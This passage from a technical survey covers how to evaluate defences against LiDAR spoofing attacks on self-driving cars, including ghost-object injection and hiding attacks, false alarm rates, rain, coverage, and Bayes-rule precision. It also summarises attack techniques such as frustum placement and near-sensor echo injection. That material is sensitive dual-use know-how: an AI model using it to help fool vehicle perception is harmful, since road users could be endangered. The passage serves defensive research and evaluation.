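| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 35% | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 39% | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 35% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Object detectors that resist hiding attacks tend to be easier to fool with ghosts. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the nine detectors on each kind of attack, the two rankings were inversely related, and one explained 87% of the variation in the other. They conclude that models with better scores on clean data resist hiding better but are more vulnerable to ghosts.

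The number of frames separates the models more neatly than the clean score does. All four multi-frame models have higher ghost rates and lower 60° hiding rates than any of the five single-frame models. CenterPoint-4f has a much lower clean score than DSVT but a higher ghost rate. The sample is less varied than it looks because MSF and PTT both start from CenterPoint-4f's proposed boxes.

The trade-off itself is probably real, since *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* found a similar one between training sets. Models trained on nuScenes and Lyft data were easy to fool with ghosts but resisted hiding attacks, while models trained on Waymo and Apollo data showed the opposite pattern. A detector that accepts a handful of returns as a car will detect a half-erased car, but it will also detect a ghost made of only a few returns.

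Ghosts barely change the benchmark score. PTT scored 74.9 without an attack and between 74.7 and 75.0 with ghosts, because one extra box makes little difference among many real ones. A stricter confidence threshold would not remove all the ghosts, since in most settings at least a fifth of them had a confidence above 0.7.

The 70% overlap criterion lowers the ASR for ghost attacks and raises it for hiding attacks. Suppose the object detector draws a box that overlaps the target by 60%. If the target is a ghost, the attack counts as a failure, although the car may brake. If the target is a real vehicle, the attack counts as a success, although the detector has found something there. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* instead counted any overlap as a detection, which would reverse both results. Ghost and hiding rates from ATLAS are therefore hard to compare with each other or with older figures.

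Ghosts fixed to the road fooled every model more often than ghosts that kept pace with the car. Density at long range is a more likely reason than motion, which can't explain the difference for models that process only one frame. At 50 km/h, a ghost that ends up 15 to 20 metres away starts about 60 metres away, where a real car would have far fewer than 500 returns.

For hiding, the share of returns deleted matters more than the width of the sector. PTT missed 99% of targets when the attack deleted all returns within 20°, but only about half when it deleted 90% within 50° or 60°. The choice to model the attack on the AT128 is therefore important. On the XT32, Sato and colleagues removed only 38% of returns in a 60° sector, and the hiding rates in the last column would probably be much lower with that figure. Neither sensor recorded the Waymo drives.

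The length of the attack matters for multi-frame models. With a 40° sector, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of targets in the first attacked frame and about 90% once all four frames in its memory were under attack. In the first clean frame after the attack, the miss rate dropped to about 15%. A test that attacks only single frames, like the test of 3D-TC2, would make this model look much safer than it is.

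Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method makes models mistake ghosts for real objects. Developers often copy labelled objects from one scene and paste them into others to create more examples, and the pasted objects can break the same rules about blocked beams as a carelessly made ghost. As a possible remedy, the researchers tested a module for PHiM that predicts which areas are occupied and filters out data that do not fit. It lowered the ASR for hiding in all six variants, but by at most 4.6 percentage points, and by less than one point in three of them. For ghosts, the ASR rose in five variants and fell slightly in one. The average rise was 2.4 points, compared with "approximately 3" in the paper's text.

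These results fit the training explanation, but a direct test would require a model trained without pasted objects. The module also raised PHiM's clean score from 49.0 to 54.3 (both versions had a twentieth of the usual training data), so it may simply have made the model more sensitive. Sun and colleagues had earlier retrained two object detectors on scenes that contained ghosts. The ASR fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for one and from 88.3% to 79.7% for the other, but both became more than 10% worse at finding the hardest real cars.

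### Synthetic attacks and physical recordings

ATLAS deletes returns without adding noise, unlike the real attack it imitates. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* describes the result of the real attack as nearly random noise, because false echoes replace the true ones at arbitrary distances. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* suggests using this noise to detect the attack. A defence that did so would detect none of the attacks in ATLAS, while a defence that looks for empty sectors would probably do better on ATLAS than on the road.

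Synthetic data can also make attacks look too strong. Most public recordings used for these tests have one main LiDAR, but many self-driving cars combine the point clouds of several, and the sensors that the attacker misses fill in the gaps. To study this, Lee and colleagues had to create their own recordings in a driving simulator. Even when they raised the limit from 200 to 400 false returns and dropped the 10° restriction, using three LiDARs instead of one cut the success of hiding attacks on vehicles by up to 83%. However, the object detector was poor at finding simulated pedestrians even without an attack, which the researchers attribute to the difference between the simulated figures and the model's training data.

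Only a few studies run the same attack both in simulation and physically. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) did so with an attack on localisation, the car's estimate of its own position. The attack succeeded in 87.2% of simulated trials, which used recorded outdoor drives, and in nearly 100% of trials on physical recordings made indoors. The agreement is encouraging, but the places were different and the physical recordings used the VLP-16, the easiest sensor to attack. The 100 physical trials per condition were also repeated runs of the localisation software on recorded data with different random seeds, not 100 separate attacks.

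Physical recordings are realistic but cover few situations. When Sato and colleagues tried to hide an obstacle from a vehicle running real driving software, they kept the speed to 5 km/h and worked only at night for safety. Such recordings can't replace thousands of synthetic samples, but testers can use them to check the synthetic ones. A tester could recreate each recorded attack synthetically and run the defence on both versions. If the defence flags many more of the synthetic versions, it is probably detecting traces of the editing.

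## Building the benign data and estimating false alarms

Benign data determine a defence's false positive rate (FPR), and attack data determine its true positive rate (TPR). Benign data seem easy to collect, since any ordinary drive will do. Because attacks are rare, a defence on a real car would spend nearly all its time on benign data, so even a small FPR would add up to many false alarms.

### Untouched objects and attack-free drives

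Testers can take benign samples from the scenes they attack, using the real objects or returns that the attack did not alter, or they can record separate drives with no attack. Bouferroum and colleagues did both for MirrorGuard.

In the attacked recordings, MirrorGuard wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million returns, or about 1 in 47,000. Most of those returns were far from the mirror, so MirrorGuard was unlikely to remove them. In the region behind suspected mirrors, it wrongly removed 48 of 33,906 returns, or about 1 in 700.

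Attacked scenes let testers compare ghosts and real objects under the same conditions. They can also reveal whether a defence removes returns from real objects near a ghost. When the researchers placed a simulated pedestrian next to a ghost, MirrorGuard removed up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's returns. A drive without an attack could not reveal this error because it would contain no ghost.

Attacked scenes can't show how often a defence raises false alarms in ordinary traffic, because testers choose them to suit the attack. For example, all nine MirrorGuard recordings come from one closed site, where the car approached the mirror at about 8 km/h. If the tester counts each frame as a sample, an attacked recording may contain no benign samples.

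Attacks can also affect some supposedly untouched objects. In the hiding variants of ATLAS, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, vehicles beside the target can lose returns too. The clean blocks between the attacks in ATLAS are ordinary benign samples for a defence that examines one frame at a time. But a defence that compares frames still holds attacked frames in memory when a clean block begins, and might raise an alarm because the ghost has vanished. Testers should report the frames at the start of each clean block separately.

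For attack-free data, Bouferroum and colleagues used two public recordings of city driving, totalling 459 scans, or about 46 seconds at ten scans a second. MirrorGuard removed nothing from the road ahead, but it wrongly removed returns elsewhere on three occasions, each time from a dark object. At most 0.0134% of returns were affected, but three mistakes in 46 seconds would be more than 200 an hour if these recordings were typical.

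The researchers also replayed their simulated attacks with the mirror's reflection switched off. Any return that MirrorGuard removes from such a copy is a mistake, and any difference between the two versions must come from the reflection. MirrorGuard removed nothing in 4,844 scans. This is limited evidence that false alarms are rare, because all the scans come from one simulated junction. The researchers had also set the brightness threshold for a suspected mirror above the highest value in an attack-free simulated drive. The simulator also doesn't produce reflections from windows or wet roads, the ordinary reflections most likely to confuse this defence.

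### Ordinary conditions that resemble attacks

Several common conditions produce the same patterns that defences look for:

- **Partly hidden cars** can be as sparse as a ghost and appear just as suddenly.
- **Missing ground returns** leave holes that look like shadows. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) notes that sensor noise and sensor limitations can cause such holes, and that a defence which searches for the shadows of hidden objects may mistake them for an attack. Attackers can also make holes on purpose. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, did so with materials that LiDAR measures poorly.
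- **Mirror-like surfaces** such as windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies can have the same effects as an attacker's mirror, as Yahia and colleagues explain.
- **Dark surfaces** return little light, and so do objects seen in a mirror. In Bouferroum and colleagues' recordings, a test based on darkness alone caught 59% of the ghost's returns when it wrongly flagged 5% of the others. With about 105,000 returns in a scan, that would be roughly 5,000 mistakes per scan.

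Removing a car reflected in a shop window would help the object detector, but it counts as a false alarm, like CARLO's removal of the flower bed. Testers who include shop windows should report these cases separately from the removal of real objects. Bouferroum and colleagues found no removals on the road ahead when their city drives passed a row of shopfronts, but they leave a dedicated test of glass facades and wet roads to future work.

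### Rain

Raindrops absorb and scatter laser light. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, model the power of an echo as

P = (ρ / z²) × exp(−0.02 × R^0.6 × z)

where ρ is the surface's reflectivity, z is its distance in metres and R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. For a surface 20 metres away, rain of 5 mm an hour leaves about 35% of the power that would return in dry weather, and rain of 30 mm an hour leaves about 5%.

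Separately, a thin film of water on the road acts like a mirror and sends the beam onwards instead of back to the sensor, so much of the ground disappears from the point cloud. *Rain-Reaper* (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) measured this from a car parked at the roadside, with 100 scenes on a wet road and 100 on a dry one. Wet ground produced at least 88% fewer returns in the area up to 30 metres ahead. For objects more than 5 metres away, the shadow area contained about 300 returns on the dry road and almost none on the wet one.

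The researchers then inserted simulated ghost cars into these scenes and found that Shadow-Catcher was ineffective beyond 10 metres on the wet road. Ghosts pass the shadow check there because the area behind them is already empty on a wet road. Real objects presumably pass more easily too, so rain would lower both the TPR and the FPR.

Rain should have the opposite effect on a defence that searches for the shadows of hidden objects, because a wet road leaves many shadow-like holes in the sensor data. Capraru and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit these holes by adding about ten returns, which the defence classifies as a hidden object.

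Heavy rain could also cause false alarms in defences that compare an object's density with its distance. In Capraru and colleagues' simulations of a 16-laser LiDAR, a real car 20 to 24 metres away produced 37 to 46 returns in clear weather and at most 19 in heavy rain. A defence that expects about 40 returns might mistake the real car for a sparse ghost. But the object detector also found the car much less often in heavy rain, so the defence would have fewer real cars to check.

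Capraru and colleagues argue that changes in rainfall will cause false alarms in defences that compare frames, and cite a case in which rainfall rose from 2 to 12 mm an hour in less than 30 seconds. That is fairly slow for a defence that compares frames a tenth of a second apart. Returns that drop out at random from one frame to the next seem a more likely cause of false alarms.

Neither article measured a defence's FPR in rain, so the size of these effects is unknown. *Rain-Reaper* describes KITTI as clear-weather data, so FPRs measured on KITTI, including Shadow-Catcher's 6.9%, don't cover rain. Testers could fill part of this gap with *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of LiDAR recordings in emulated rain published for research on removing the effects of raindrops.

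### Clean-data tests of two cleaning defences

Some cleaning defences try to recover a hidden vehicle by deleting the returns that confuse the object detector. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, built one against attackers who hide a car by placing objects such as cardboard or a ball on or around it. The defence

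1. looks for a vehicle-like cluster of returns ahead that the object detector has not reported as a vehicle,
2. uses a neural network to estimate the surface of a vehicle inside the cluster,
3. deletes returns that are too far from this surface, and
4. passes the cleaned point cloud to the object detector.

The researchers define the detection rate as the share of attacked frames in which the defence finds the hidden vehicle. The rate was between 88% and 95% on KITTI data. It excludes benign frames, so a defence that reported a vehicle at every unexplained cluster could score 100%. A 2026 poster by Zhang, Liu and colleagues lists only this rate and processing time as metrics.

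The full paper tests for false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that billboards, snow and fog can produce suspicious clusters, so they simulated a car approaching four kinds of roadside object in six street scenes. The defence made the object detector report a vehicle that wasn't there in 2.1% of frames with a bus shelter, 1.3% with a billboard, 1.1% with a traffic barricade and none with a traffic drum.

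These rates are low per frame, but the errors add up over an encounter. The car started about 35 metres away and drove at 25 km/h, so each approach lasted about five seconds, or 50 frames at ten frames a second. At 2.1%, a bus shelter would produce an average of one false vehicle per approach, though the published averages can't rule out that the errors all came from a few approaches. The test covers difficult objects that an ordinary drive might miss, but calculating a rate per hour would require data on how often cars pass them. The researchers did not test false alarms on ordinary real driving.

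*Depth Priors-informed Purification Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents DPP, a defence that uses simpler rules. DPP keeps a return only if its distance differs by more than 20 cm from that of a neighbouring return, then discards whole scan lines that lack a long enough smooth stretch. On KITTI, it defeated 88% to 95% of attacks that had succeeded without it, but this figure again covers only attacked frames.

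DPP's results on clean data depend heavily on whether they are measured per return or per vehicle. The two filters kept 28.8% of clean returns in the suspicious regions, so the FPR per return is 71.2%. But in a test on 400 clean frames, the object detector still found more than 95% of vehicles after filtering. The remaining returns mostly trace the outline of the vehicle, which is apparently enough for the detector.

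Losing up to 5% of vehicles in normal driving would still be serious, but it probably wouldn't happen. DPP filters only clusters that don't match any of the object detector's boxes, so it shouldn't filter a car the detector has found. The greater risk may be that filtering makes a hedge or a wall look like a vehicle. Xu and colleagues give no rate for this error.

### From a rate to a number of alarms

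To convert an FPR into alarms, multiply it by the number of benign samples the defence judges in a given time. Shadow-Catcher wrongly flags 6.9% of real objects at the threshold its developers chose. With 10 objects in each frame and 10 frames a second, it would raise

0.069 × 10 × 10 = 6.9 false alarms a second,

or almost 25,000 an hour. The defence judges 360,000 objects an hour at this pace, so to raise only one false alarm an hour it would need an FPR of about 0.0003%.

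This average holds even if errors are not independent, that is, even if an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely. But independence affects how the alarms are distributed across objects. Suppose each object stays in view for five seconds, or 50 frames, so that the car meets 7,200 objects an hour. With an FPR of 6.9% and independent errors, the defence will flag 97% of these objects at least once (1 − 0.931⁵⁰), or about 7,000 an hour. With the same FPR, if it makes the same decision about an object in all 50 frames, it will flag only about 500 objects an hour, but each for the full five seconds.

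Real errors are probably closer to the second pattern, because Shadow-Catcher's false alarms depend on what stands behind an object, and a car parked in front of a lorry will still be in front of it a tenth of a second later.

### How many alarms are correct

On the road, a defence's precision depends on how common ghosts are, which is called the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged object is a ghost:

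P(ghost | flag) = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where p is the share of objects that are ghosts. If 1 object in 100,000 is a ghost, Shadow-Catcher's TPR of 94% and FPR of 6.9% give

0.94 × 0.00001 / (0.94 × 0.00001 + 0.069 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00014,

so about 1 flag in 7,300 is correct. In a test with equal numbers of ghosts and real objects, the same defence would have a precision of 93%.

The base rate in this example is invented, and it is probably too high. At 100 objects a second, it corresponds to a three-second attack about every eight hours of driving. If attacks are rarer, an even smaller share of flags will be correct.

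Catching more ghosts would barely help, because even with a TPR of 100%, only about 1 flag in 6,900 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.0009%. A defence with a TPR of only 50% and an FPR of 0.001% would be far more useful by this measure, since about a third of its flags would be correct.

Combining several flags requires independent frames, although the calculation for a single flag doesn't. Each independent flag would multiply the odds of a ghost by 0.94 / 0.069, or about 14. If the defence keeps making the same mistake about the same car, further flags add almost no evidence, which limits the benefit of requiring alarms in several frames.

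### How much driving a test needs

A defence that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them on the road. If its true false alarm probability is p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without one. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n for large n.

The same rule applies to driving time. To show with 95% confidence that a defence raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours of driving with no false alarms. If one occurs, they need about 4,700 hours in total.

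Public datasets are far too small for this. The KITTI object detection set has 14,999 frames, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, or 25 minutes at ten frames a second. The part of Waymo Open that ATLAS uses lasts about 65 minutes. The full nuScenes set has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, and the original Waymo Open release had 1,150. For each dataset, the table gives the highest hourly false alarm rate that would still be plausible if a defence raised no false alarms on it.

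| Benign data | Driving time | 95% upper bound on false alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two city drives used for MirrorGuard | 46 seconds | 235 |
| KITTI object detection set | 25 minutes | 7.2 |
| Waymo Open drives used in ATLAS | 65 minutes | 2.8 |
| nuScenes | 5.6 hours | 0.5 |
| Waymo Open, original release | 6.4 hours | 0.5 |
| Needed for one per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 0.001 |

A defence that raised no false alarms on all of KITTI, nuScenes and the original Waymo set could still raise one about every four hours of driving.

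Counting frames instead of hours makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because the frames of one clip are so alike. If any two frames in a clip have a correlation of r, then m frames are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, the 200 frames of a 20-second clip are worth only two. For the same reason, MirrorGuard's 4,844 clean simulated scans are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.06% per scan. But they come from only 27 drives, and with the drive as the unit, the upper bound is about 11% per drive. Even that is optimistic, since some of the drives differ only by a 30 cm shift in the starting position.

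Testers can't remove this correlation, but they can account for it by resampling blocks of consecutive scans instead of single scans when they estimate uncertainty. Bouferroum and colleagues did this for MirrorGuard's results on real recordings. For one recording of 25 scans, precision was 94%, with a 95% interval from 83% to 100%.

Testers can also save time by concentrating on known look-alikes. Suppose a car passes 20 bus shelters an hour, and shelters should cause less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The false-alarm rate must then be below 1 in 20,000 approaches, so testers need about 60,000 independent approaches without a false alarm. At five seconds each, that is 83 hours of recordings instead of 3,000. They would need many different shelters, though, and the result would cover only shelters. Testers still need ordinary driving to find look-alikes they hadn't thought of.

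## Samples outside a defence's region of interest

Few defences check every object that a car meets. Shadow-Catcher's developers, for example, set its effective distance at 10 metres. A defence's region of interest is the set of samples that its developers intend it to classify, and its coverage is the share of all samples in that region. Testers can drop the samples outside the region or count them as unflagged. The same defence can have a detection rate of 95% if they drop those samples and 38% if they count them as unflagged.

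### What limits the region

Hau and colleagues derived the 10-metre limit from the density of the point cloud, using the usual assumption that an attacker can inject at most 200 false returns. Real pedestrians in KITTI average 455 returns at 5 to 10 metres but only 207 at 10 to 15 metres, so beyond 10 metres the attacker has enough returns to imitate one completely. A 2-by-2-metre patch of ground also produces fewer returns at longer range, with 859 at 5 to 10 metres and 288 at 10 to 15 metres. Since each false return replaces a real one further along the same beam, a dense enough ghost also creates a convincing shadow. Hau and colleagues call the 10-metre limit conservative and expect LiDARs with more lasers to extend it.

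By the same reasoning, the region shrinks as attackers improve. Sato and colleagues later injected at least 1,000 false returns at driving speed, more than twice as many as a pedestrian produces at 5 to 10 metres. If that result carries over to a sensor like KITTI's, Shadow-Catcher's region for pedestrians ends at about 5 metres. Hau and colleagues accept that no defence would be viable against an attacker who can match the sensor's density.

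A defence may also work only for some classes of object. Sun and colleagues tested CARLO only on vehicles, because object detectors were still poor at finding KITTI's pedestrians and cyclists, but they expected the method to work for other classes. Hau and colleagues tested their own version of CARLO on pedestrians. They moved the returns from 60 real pedestrians to a spot 6 metres ahead of the car, then made a sparse copy of each with 60 returns to imitate an attacker's ghost pedestrian. CARLO's measure of free space couldn't separate the two groups, because it was zero for most pedestrians in both. A pedestrian's box is so small that even a few returns leave little free space in it. CARLO's quicker preliminary check also gave overlapping scores for the two groups.

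Hau and colleagues looked for shadows in 120 KITTI scenes and could not assign one to 10 of the 607 objects, for example because a person was standing in front of a vehicle. These were under 2% of all objects, but they included 4 of the 45 pedestrians (9%) and only 5 of the 444 cars (1%). A defence that skipped such objects would leave pedestrians unchecked far more often than cars.

Shadow-Catcher doesn't skip them, so some become false alarms. Many missed ghosts have the opposite cause, because they stand where the LiDAR had already recorded no ground returns. If a tester declared both situations to be outside the region, Shadow-Catcher's published rates would improve even though the defence itself would be unchanged.

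CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and 3D-TC2 also need a box from the object detector. In the test of 3D-TC2, SECOND reported only 158 of the 362 ghost pedestrians, so coverage was 44%. Leaving out the other 204 is reasonable if the planner relies on boxes alone. But a hidden object has no box, so coverage of hiding attacks is zero. For this reason, Hau and Demetriou describe Shadow-Catcher as blind to them.

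ADoPT works without boxes but compares each frame with ten earlier ones, so it can't run its usual check in the first second after the sensor starts. It also has trouble with ghosts that touch a real object, because it treats the two as one cluster of points. Cho and colleagues count these ghosts as misses but argue that they matter little, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. Their argument probably holds for a ghost car attached to a parked car, but less so for one that sticks out into the lane.

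Some defences depend on conditions outside the car. *Navigating Threats* describes FDII, in which nearby vehicles exchange LiDAR scans and look for discrepancies. FDII has no coverage when no other vehicles are nearby.

### How coverage changes the rates

Suppose a defence never raises an alarm outside its region. Its rates over all samples are then

overall TPR = attack coverage × TPR inside the region
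overall FPR = benign coverage × FPR inside the region

Attack coverage is the share of attack samples inside the region of interest, and benign coverage is the share of benign samples inside it. The two can differ widely for the same region because objects appear in different places in attacks than in ordinary traffic.

The table works through an invented test with 1,000 attack samples and 10,000 benign ones.

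| | Attack samples | Benign samples |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Inside the region | 400 | 2,000 |
| Flagged | 380 | 100 |
| Coverage | 40% | 20% |
| Share flagged, inside the region | 95% | 5% |
| Share flagged, all samples | 38% | 1% |

Both pairs of rates are correct. The 95% TPR and 5% FPR measure how well the defence judges the samples it was built for, while the 38% TPR and 1% FPR measure how often it responds across all samples in the test.

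A tester who discards only the attack samples outside the region gets a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. This pair is misleading because the two rates cover different regions. The FPR is low mainly because the 8,000 benign samples that the defence ignored count as true negatives, yet the tester leaves the 600 attacks it also ignored out of the TPR.

This can happen without anyone deleting data. A team that builds a defence against nearby ghosts will naturally insert its ghosts nearby, then measure false alarms on complete driving recordings. If the defence never raises an alarm beyond 10 metres, every distant car in the recordings lowers the FPR, but the TPR doesn't fall because there are no distant ghosts for the defence to miss.

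The mismatch also distorts estimates of how a defence would perform on the road. Suppose 1 object in 1,000 is a ghost and the ghosts are distributed as they were in the test. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged object is a ghost is 3.7% using the overall rates, but 8.7% using the mismatched pair of rates.

The defence raised 480 flags, of which 380 were correct, so its precision is 79% whether or not the tester counts the samples outside the region. If a paper reports only precision and recall inside the region, readers therefore cannot tell that the defence ignored 60% of the attacks.

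Some defences do give verdicts outside the zone for which their developers tested them. The full formula for the TPR is then

overall TPR = C × TPR inside + (1 − C) × TPR outside,

where C is the attack coverage, and the FPR follows the same pattern with benign coverage. CARLO shows that including distant benign samples can also make a defence look worse. Sun and colleagues placed all their ghosts at 5 to 8 metres, but the real vehicles that CARLO wrongly flagged were all at least 40 metres away. On benign vehicles from the near zone alone, it would have had no false alarms.

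### Whether outside samples should count

Developers have good reasons to report results inside the region. A defence that can check cars but not pedestrians may still be useful, and a self-driving car could run several defences that each handle a different class or distance. An engineer combining them needs the rates for each region. An overall TPR would be less useful, because it depends on how many distant ghosts the tester included. Counting it as a failure when a defence gives no verdict could also encourage developers to make the defence guess where it has no evidence, which would raise false alarms.

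The main objection is that attackers choose where to attack. Traffic determines benign coverage, and testers can measure it on ordinary drives, but attack coverage in a test is only an assumption about what attackers will do. If attackers learn that a defence stops at 10 metres and place every ghost at 12 metres, attack coverage and the overall TPR both fall to zero, however well the defence works at 8 metres.

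This objection matters only if attacks outside the region can do harm, which depends partly on the car's speed. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h, even with no reaction time. At these speeds, it has to respond well before an obstacle is within 10 metres. Shadow-Catcher's region may be large enough for a car moving slowly through a car park, but at city speeds a ghost could trigger emergency braking before the defence examines it.

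Attackers already exploit similar limits in driving software. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that uses the automatic removal of returns very close to the LiDAR. With a Velodyne VLP-16, Baidu Apollo discards returns within 90 cm, and Autoware, another open driving system, discards those within 40 cm. An attacker can place false echoes inside this zone so that the sensor records them instead of the real ones. The software then deletes the false echoes, which leaves the real object missing from the point cloud.

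Testers may also make a defence look better by redrawing the region after seeing the results. In the worked example, the defence missed 20 of the 400 attacks inside its region. If the tester finds that 15 of the missed ghosts stood beside a wall and decides that the defence was never meant for such places, the TPR inside the region rises from 95% to 380 / 385, or 99%. Attack coverage drops only from 40% to 38.5%, which few readers would notice even if the tester reported it. The overall TPR stays at 38%, because moving missed attacks out of the region changes neither the number of flags nor the number of attacks.

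The rates for samples inside the region of interest are better for judging the method, and the overall rates are better for judging the protection it gives, provided the attack data resemble what an attacker would do.

### Tests beyond the near-front zone

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested these limits most thoroughly, in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They rebuilt CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, for which no source code was available, and tested them on KITTI data. CARLO sharply cut the ASR for ordinary ghosts 5 to 8 metres ahead, as Sun and colleagues had reported, but at 30 metres the ASR was about as high as with no defence. For ghosts with 200 returns at 30 metres, CARLO did little better than random guessing at any threshold they used.

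At 30 metres, the returns from a real car are about as sparse as those from a ghost, so CARLO has little basis for distinguishing them. Making CARLO reject real cars also became easier at long range. Adding 200 randomly placed returns behind a real car 50 metres away caused CARLO to reject it in more than 40% of attempts.

These results show that the published figure for CARLO applies only at close range, where Hallyburton and colleagues obtained results similar to that figure.

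The researchers also designed a harder attack, the frustum attack, which places the ghost directly in front of or behind a real car as seen from the victim's sensors. A camera can't easily measure how far away the real car is, so its image appears consistent with the false LiDAR returns. When the ghost is behind the car, few beams would have reached that spot anyway, which removes the evidence CARLO relies on.

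To test the defences, they injected 10, 60, 100 or 200 returns at 5, 9, 12 or 16 metres behind real cars. They ran each combination on 200 frames for seven object detectors, which gave nearly 25,000 attacks per defence. CARLO missed between 92.3% and 100% of the ghosts, depending on the object detector. SVF, a modified object detector that Sun and colleagues designed to resist ghosts, still accepted 90.3%.

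With PointPillars as the object detector, 91.0% of the ghosts survived Shadow-Catcher. With Frustum PointNets, which combines camera and LiDAR data, 57.8% survived. Almost all of these ghosts were outside Shadow-Catcher's stated region, because a ghost at least 5 metres behind a car can be within 10 metres of the sensor only if the car is within 5 metres. The survival rates are therefore weak evidence about the 94% TPR that Hau and colleagues measured at 5 to 8 metres. The test also changes both the distance and the position behind a real car, so it can't separate their effects.

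Distance doesn't fully explain Shadow-Catcher's weaker performance. Hallyburton and colleagues also tested it on ordinary ghosts at 5 to 8 metres, well inside its region of interest, and it still performed worse than in the original study. They attribute the difference to the original test, in which Hau and colleagues tuned the defence on the test data, used bounding boxes drawn by people and tried only a few ghosts.

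Shadow-Catcher also rejected 68.0% of real objects with PointPillars and 96.9% with Frustum PointNets, compared with 6.9% in the original study. The attack may explain part of this gap, since a ghost behind a real car puts false returns in that car's shadow. The researchers don't specify whether they counted every real object or only the cars in front of the ghosts. If they counted only those cars, the figures measure the attack's effect on real objects rather than false alarms in ordinary traffic.

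Hallyburton and colleagues also discarded every real car that the object detector missed before the attack, because such a car would otherwise count as successfully hidden. This is sensible for hiding attacks, but the same rule also limited which cars could serve as targets for ghosts. It probably removed many distant and half-covered cars, but the paper doesn't report how many.

The researchers judged a fourth defence, LIFE, without running it. LIFE compares LiDAR data with images from a stereo camera. Its developers, Liu and Park, had already stated that it can't detect false returns behind or very near real objects, which is where the frustum attack puts them. Anyone who read Liu and Park's paper closely could have designed an attack to exploit this gap.

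The researchers added a tracker and showed that distant ghosts can affect driving. In one simulation, the real car was 35 metres away at an intersection. The attacker injected 65 returns ten times over two seconds, starting the ghost behind the real car and moving it towards the victim. Frustum PointNets reported eight of the ten ghosts at positions that the tracker accepted, and the tracker then predicted a collision in just over a second.

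In another simulation, the victim was following a car on a motorway. Five injections of 60 returns over one second made the car ahead appear to accelerate away, which would make adaptive cruise control speed up. A defence that ignored everything beyond 10 metres would have missed most or all of these injections. The simulations also weaken Sun and colleagues' argument that errors at 40 metres don't matter. A single error at that distance may not matter, but a tracker uses distant detections to predict where a car will be when it is close.

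The physical evidence is more limited. In the experiments with a real LiDAR and laser, the attacker and the victim were always stationary, although the target car moved in some of them.

### Coverage in other published tests

Hau and Demetriou clearly state the region they search for hidden objects, which is 10 metres wide and extends 30 metres ahead of the car. In 7,480 KITTI scenes, this region contained 10,426 labelled objects, and their method matched shadows to 10,259 of them, a TPR of 98.4%. They imitated a hiding attack by simply removing an object's label from the list of reported objects.

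The coverage isn't reported, but it can be roughly estimated. The region contained 1.4 objects per scene, compared with 5.1 in the 120 scenes that Hau and colleagues checked by hand. Coverage was therefore about 28%, and the TPR over all labelled objects was about 27%. The 27% shouldn't be read as a failure rate for driving, because many of the other objects were far away or far to the side, where a hidden object is less dangerous. Distant objects can still matter, though, because a car travelling at 100 km/h needs more than 30 metres to stop.

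Most of the 167 missed objects were near the edge of the region. An object can lie inside the region while its shadow falls outside, because shadows point away from the sensor. For example, if an object is 10 metres ahead and 4.5 metres to the left, a beam that just passes it reaches the left edge of the region, 5 metres from the centre line, only 1.1 metres further on. The defence never examines the shadow beyond that edge. Hau and Demetriou kept these objects in the count and explained the errors. This was better than excluding them as impossible to judge, which would have pushed the TPR towards 100%. Developers can reduce the problem by having the defence examine a wider area than the one in which it judges objects.

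The reported FPR of 11.9% is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give its denominator. The numerator is the number of obstacles that match no labelled object, such as road dividers and traffic lights. The usual denominator, all benign samples, doesn't fit because KITTI has no labels for road dividers. Since the defence searches for shadows, a tester could divide by the number of shadows in the region that have an innocent cause, or report false alarms per scene.

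Shadow-Catcher's own test probably used different regions for attacks and benign data. All the ghosts were 5 to 8 metres away, but Hau and colleagues state no distance limit for the real objects. A later step of the same study uses 2,202 real shadows from the 600 test scenes, or 3.7 per scene. Hau and Demetriou found only 1.4 objects per scene in a region reaching 30 metres ahead, so most of the real objects must have been more than 10 metres from the car. The 6.9% FPR was then measured largely on objects outside the region of interest, and the rate within 10 metres could be higher or lower.

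This also affects the estimate of almost 25,000 false alarms an hour, which assumed that Shadow-Catcher checks all ten objects in a frame. If only one in ten is within 10 metres and the defence doesn't check the others, the number falls to about 2,500, but the car is also less protected.

Hau and colleagues inserted 600 ghosts but use 543 ghost shadows in the same later step, and they don't explain what happened to the other 57. The 94% TPR comes from an earlier step, so the missing ghosts may not affect it, but readers can't check this.

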